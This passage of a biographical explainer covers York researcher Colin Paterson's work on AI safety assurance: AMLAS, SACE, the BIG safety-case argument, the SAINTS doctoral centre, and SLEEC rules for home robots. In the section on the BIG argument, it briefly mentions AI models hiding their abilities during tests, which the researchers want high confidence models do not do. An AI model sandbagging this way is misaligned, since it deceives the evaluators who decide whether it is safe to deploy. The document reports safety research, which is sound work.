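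To address the restriction to a single component, the AAIP later introduced SACE, a method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes SACE as the first of its kind. The programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, has since added the BIG argument for whole AI systems.

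Paterson also worked on the wider approach, co-authoring *The Safety of Autonomy* with McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them.

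## What is his position now, and what does he say about AI safety?

Paterson is a senior lecturer in computer science at York and works at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), which succeeded the AAIP. He signed *Reimagining trustworthy autonomous systems*, an article the CfAA posted on 28 January 2023, as a lecturer. By August 2024 the career slide in his Leeds talk ended with "Senior Lecturer", and the CfAA's *Our team* page listed him under the same title in August 2026. His University of York homepage still listed him as a lecturer in January 2026, but it is probably out of date, since its account of his career stops at his postdoctoral work.

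The staff page also dates his first doctorate to 1993 and describes the consultancy where he was technical director as part of a large accountancy firm. Bard may therefore also have been right that he worked for RSM Bentley Jennison, which was an accountancy firm.

### The centre, the institute and SAINTS

The CfAA continues the partnership between Lloyd's Register Foundation and York, with many of the same people. John McDermid directs it and Ibrahim Habli is its research director. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes a £10 million partnership but lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, a period that includes the AAIP. Paterson also belongs to York's High Integrity Systems group. According to the University of York's *High Integrity Systems Research Group*, its members developed goal structuring notation, a widely used way to diagram a safety case.

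The centre is based at the Institute for Safe Autonomy, a York laboratory that McDermid runs with Ana MacIntosh. In a September 2024 interview with the University of York, Paterson said he was working with colleagues there on a platform for trying out York's assurance guidance in practice. He was looking forward to working with robots again and to finding out how well his ideas worked outside a paper.

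SAINTS is a £16.2 million doctoral centre funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* calls it the country's first PhD programme wholly dedicated to the safety of AI. It runs from April 2024 to September 2032, according to the university's research portal, which lists Habli as principal investigator and Paterson as one of eight co-investigators. Paterson called himself the "training lead" in the interview, but its introduction gives his title as "Training co-lead" and his own slide gives it as "Co-Director for training", so he probably shares the job.

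He designs the programme of study at SAINTS. Research there covers law, philosophy, sociology and health as well as computer science, so he has to provide modules that give the students a common vocabulary. He also prepares them for their first job after the PhD. The students mainly research how to keep a system safe for its whole life, including when its developers retrain it or its surroundings change, and how people and increasingly autonomous machines can safely share control.

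### Ships, cars and mines

His main current project outside SAINTS is "A Star to Steer By", on ships that navigate by AI. Habli leads it, with Paterson as co-investigator and Philippa Ryan as the third member of the York team. Their partner is DNV, a classification society, which means it sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them. The agreement is worth £750,000, according to DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*.

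The team will work out what an AI navigation system must do to be safe, then turn those requirements into safety argument patterns. They will test the patterns on real navigation systems, examining each model both alone and as part of the ship and the waters around it. DNV's staff will check that the requirements are practical for operators and regulators. DNV calls it a four-year project, but the portal's dates, September 2025 to September 2028, span three years. When the partners visited each other in early 2026, the York researchers presented initial lines of enquiry, and the two doctoral students DNV is funding had not yet started, according to DNV's *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits*.

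Two recent joint papers follow on from AMLAS. One is an October 2025 case study on traceable safety requirements for a car's perception component, led by Sepeedeh Shahbeigi Roudposhti with Paterson among its six authors. "Traceable" means an engineer can follow each technical figure back to the danger it guards against. This work was still needed after AMLAS, whose example figures were only illustrations.

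The other is *Safe Machine Learning: Why Performance Is Not Enough*, which Hawkins, Paterson, Habli and Markus Borg published in *IEEE Software* in March 2026. Borg led the SMIRK trial, which illustrates the title because the system met its accuracy requirement but missed far more men than women.

The database entry *Colin Paterson* also lists two 2025 papers that he co-wrote. One is about detecting inputs unlike the training data, and the other presents INSYTE, a scheme for classifying AI systems, from traditional programs to agents.

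Nawshin Mannan Proma, a York doctoral student, wrote a June 2026 paper on operating conditions with Paterson, Hawkins and three others. A drone in an underground mine can meet far more combinations of conditions, such as light and tunnel width, than anyone could simulate, and much of random testing takes place in wide, bright tunnels where little goes wrong. The researchers therefore use fuzzy sets to estimate which combinations are risky.

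An ordinary set has a sharp edge. If "narrow" means under three metres, a tunnel of 2.9 metres is narrow and one of 3.1 metres is not. A fuzzy set gives each tunnel a degree of narrowness between 0 and 1, and expert rules then combine the degrees, for example that dark, narrow tunnels are high-risk. In the simplest textbook scheme, a rule with two conditions applies only as strongly as the weaker one:

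$$\text{risk} = \min(\text{darkness}, \text{narrowness}).$$

A tunnel that is dark to degree 0.9 and narrow to degree 0.8 would have a risk of 0.8.

In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) tested the idea without her co-authors. She made five faulty versions of a drone's flight software and ran each in ten random situations and ten with an estimated risk above 0.7. The high-risk situations exposed the fault in 48 of 50 runs, and the random ones in 12 of 50. One version failed in all ten high-risk runs and passed all ten random ones.

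That is a large difference, but Proma gives no results for the correct software in the same tunnels. The tunnels rather than the faults may therefore have caused some of the failures. The method also depends on the experts' rules, because it never tests a situation that they wrongly rate as low-risk.

In the interview, Paterson also mentioned conformal prediction, which expresses a classifier's uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. A road-sign reader might report "30 or 80" in poor light, and the car could keep to 30 until it had a better view. He thought the method might be useful for safety but did not say he had tried it.

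### The BIG argument

AMLAS covers a single machine-learned component. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for the safety case of a whole AI system. Paterson is third of the seven authors, all from the CfAA.

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives, and states the trade-offs openly. An integrated argument links its ethical, engineering and technical claims, so new evidence about one can change the others. A grounded argument relies on established safety practice, which means starting from hazards and judging a system in the setting where people will use it.

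The argument has up to four parts:

| Part | What it has to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | PRAISE, a York method for ethical arguments |
| System | The whole system stays safe enough throughout its life, including outside its intended conditions | SACE |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the requirements that the system places on it | AMLAS |
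| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | An early outline by other researchers |

The ethics part is at the top, and the others support it. One of its claims is that no group bears a system's risks without getting any of the benefits. A system needs at least one of the two model parts, and needs both if its developers adapted a general-purpose model for a particular job.

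Habli and colleagues illustrate the AMLAS part with a model trained on past cases to recommend vasopressor doses for sepsis patients. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can send it dangerously low or high, or disturb the heartbeat. In 2,160 cases, clinicians had made a large dose change in 3%, but the model recommended one in 35%.

The researchers turned this hazard into a training requirement. They added a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises as it learns,

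$$\lambda \max(|V| - 0.75,\ 0),$$

where $V$ is the change from the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters. A change of 0.5 costs nothing, and a change of 1.0 costs $0.25\lambda$. They also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8% of cases. The example shows how a team can trace a line in the training code back to a danger for patients. It does not show that patients would do better, since nobody treated them according to the model.

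York's methods are harder to apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The methods assess safety in a particular setting, but the developers of a general-purpose model do not know all the systems that other companies will build with it. Research on safety cases for the most advanced of these models has therefore focused on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

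Habli and colleagues include both approaches. For each dangerous capability, the developers argue that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Once someone decides to use the model in, say, a hospital, they assess the risk there as well. Some behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests, are a concern in any setting, and Habli and colleagues want high confidence that models do not show them.

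They also argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own. In the weapons example, someone must also have bad intentions and the means to act on the model's advice. This is true of that example, but it is little help to a company deciding whether to release a model to millions of people, since some of them will have bad intentions.

The general-purpose part is the least developed. Habli and colleagues adapted it from an outline by Joshua Clymer and others, and noted that such work had not yet had independent scrutiny. Habli helped to provide some a year later in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which criticises Clymer's approach and others like it for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development,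 not just because the aircraft did not crash in tests. A developer of AI models would likewise have to justify earlier choices, such as changes to training that limit a model's weapons-related capabilities.

The criticism applies less to the BIG argument as a whole, which covers a system's entire life. But Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety from the start may be one of the hardest aims to achieve with the most advanced models, given how companies develop them. They also say there are few practical ways to turn ethical principles into requirements, and ask for case studies on real systems.

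More fundamentally, critics have pointed out that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and Habli and colleagues accept that organisations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The BIG argument makes the case larger, so it could worsen this problem if teams treat its parts as forms to fill in.

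### The robot and the curtains

The BIG argument is a joint position, but Paterson had already set out some of its ideas himself in his August 2024 talk in Leeds. He said that safety "is not something that can be bolted on after the event", and that engineers always work within constraints and aim for acceptable levels of safety. He warned that designers can pay too much attention to the technology and too little to the system around it. He also said that people who dislike how a system works will find a way round it, and the designers' assumptions then no longer hold.

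His clearest example was a robot in someone's home that starts with a simple rule to open the curtains when the user tells it to. The designers then add an exception for when the user is undressed, so that the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. They add a further exception so that it opens them after all if the user is also highly distressed.

Each version corrects a fault in the previous one by adding another value. The original rule respects the user's wishes, the first exception protects their privacy, and the last puts their distress ahead of privacy. The final rule can still fail, for instance if the user is distressed because someone outside can see in. The robot also has to detect whether the user is undressed or distressed, and the camera it might use for this would itself intrude on their privacy.

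York researchers call these SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Paterson has worked with them on a formal language for writing the rules and on tools that check for conflicts between them. The tools help with logical mistakes, but Paterson's slides concentrate on how experts often disagree and give inconsistent guidance. He asked whether any set of rules would "be accepted in all likely contexts". A designer could prove that the robot always follows its rules even though the rules are wrong, much as the kettle proof rested on the wrong model.

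The people who will live with such machines can help find these mistakes. In December 2022 the Institute for Safe Autonomy hosted young people with severe and complex needs from Greenacre School for a day, as part of the Reimagining TAS (trustworthy autonomous systems) project. Paterson described them as co-researchers. They saw robots for uses such as healthcare and space exploration, and asked the York team what the machines were for.

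In the afternoon they designed controls for a Lego robot, first using visual commands and then voice commands. They encountered bias and inputs unlike those the system had learned from, and worked around both. Paterson concluded that many systems rely on users adapting to them, for example by changing how they speak for voice recognition. His short article describes one day and gives no measurements, so it is better evidence of his views on design than of how well the controls worked.

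### Who is to blame?

Many AI systems only give advice and leave the decision to a person. In the Leeds talk, Paterson used a table to ask who is responsible when such a decision goes wrong:

| AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees | Success | None |
| Incorrect | Disagrees | Success | None |
| Incorrect | Agrees | Failure | ? |
| Correct | Disagrees | Failure | Human |

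He was therefore unsure only about the case in which a person follows bad advice. Someone who overrules good advice gets the blame. He wrote "Causation?" on the slide, perhaps because nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

If the table correctly describes how people assign blame, doctors have a reason to agree with the AI. A doctor who doubts its advice takes a clear personal risk by rejecting it and a less certain one by accepting it. This would weaken human oversight, which is often the main protection against the AI's mistakes. Habli and colleagues describe a similar problem in organisations where staff do not feel safe to disagree with an AI.

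### Extreme risks and regulation

In his slides, interview and workshop article, Paterson takes no position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or on how governments should regulate it. He comes closest on the last slide of the Leeds talk, which quotes a 2023 BBC report about Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Bengio said he would have put safety before usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. The slide does not give Paterson's own view of this. In the interview a month later, he said that AI would change the world, perhaps in ways people do not currently expect, and that this called for "a principled approach to safety".

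The BIG paper is more explicit. It calls research on large-scale risks from advanced models essential, but says this research leaves major gaps in dealing with the immediate harms of putting those models into safety-critical products. It rejects a choice between the two concerns. Paterson presumably agrees, as a co-author, but the paper does not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

His senior colleagues have been more involved in policy. McDermid reviewed the British government's paper on the risks of frontier AI and gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation.
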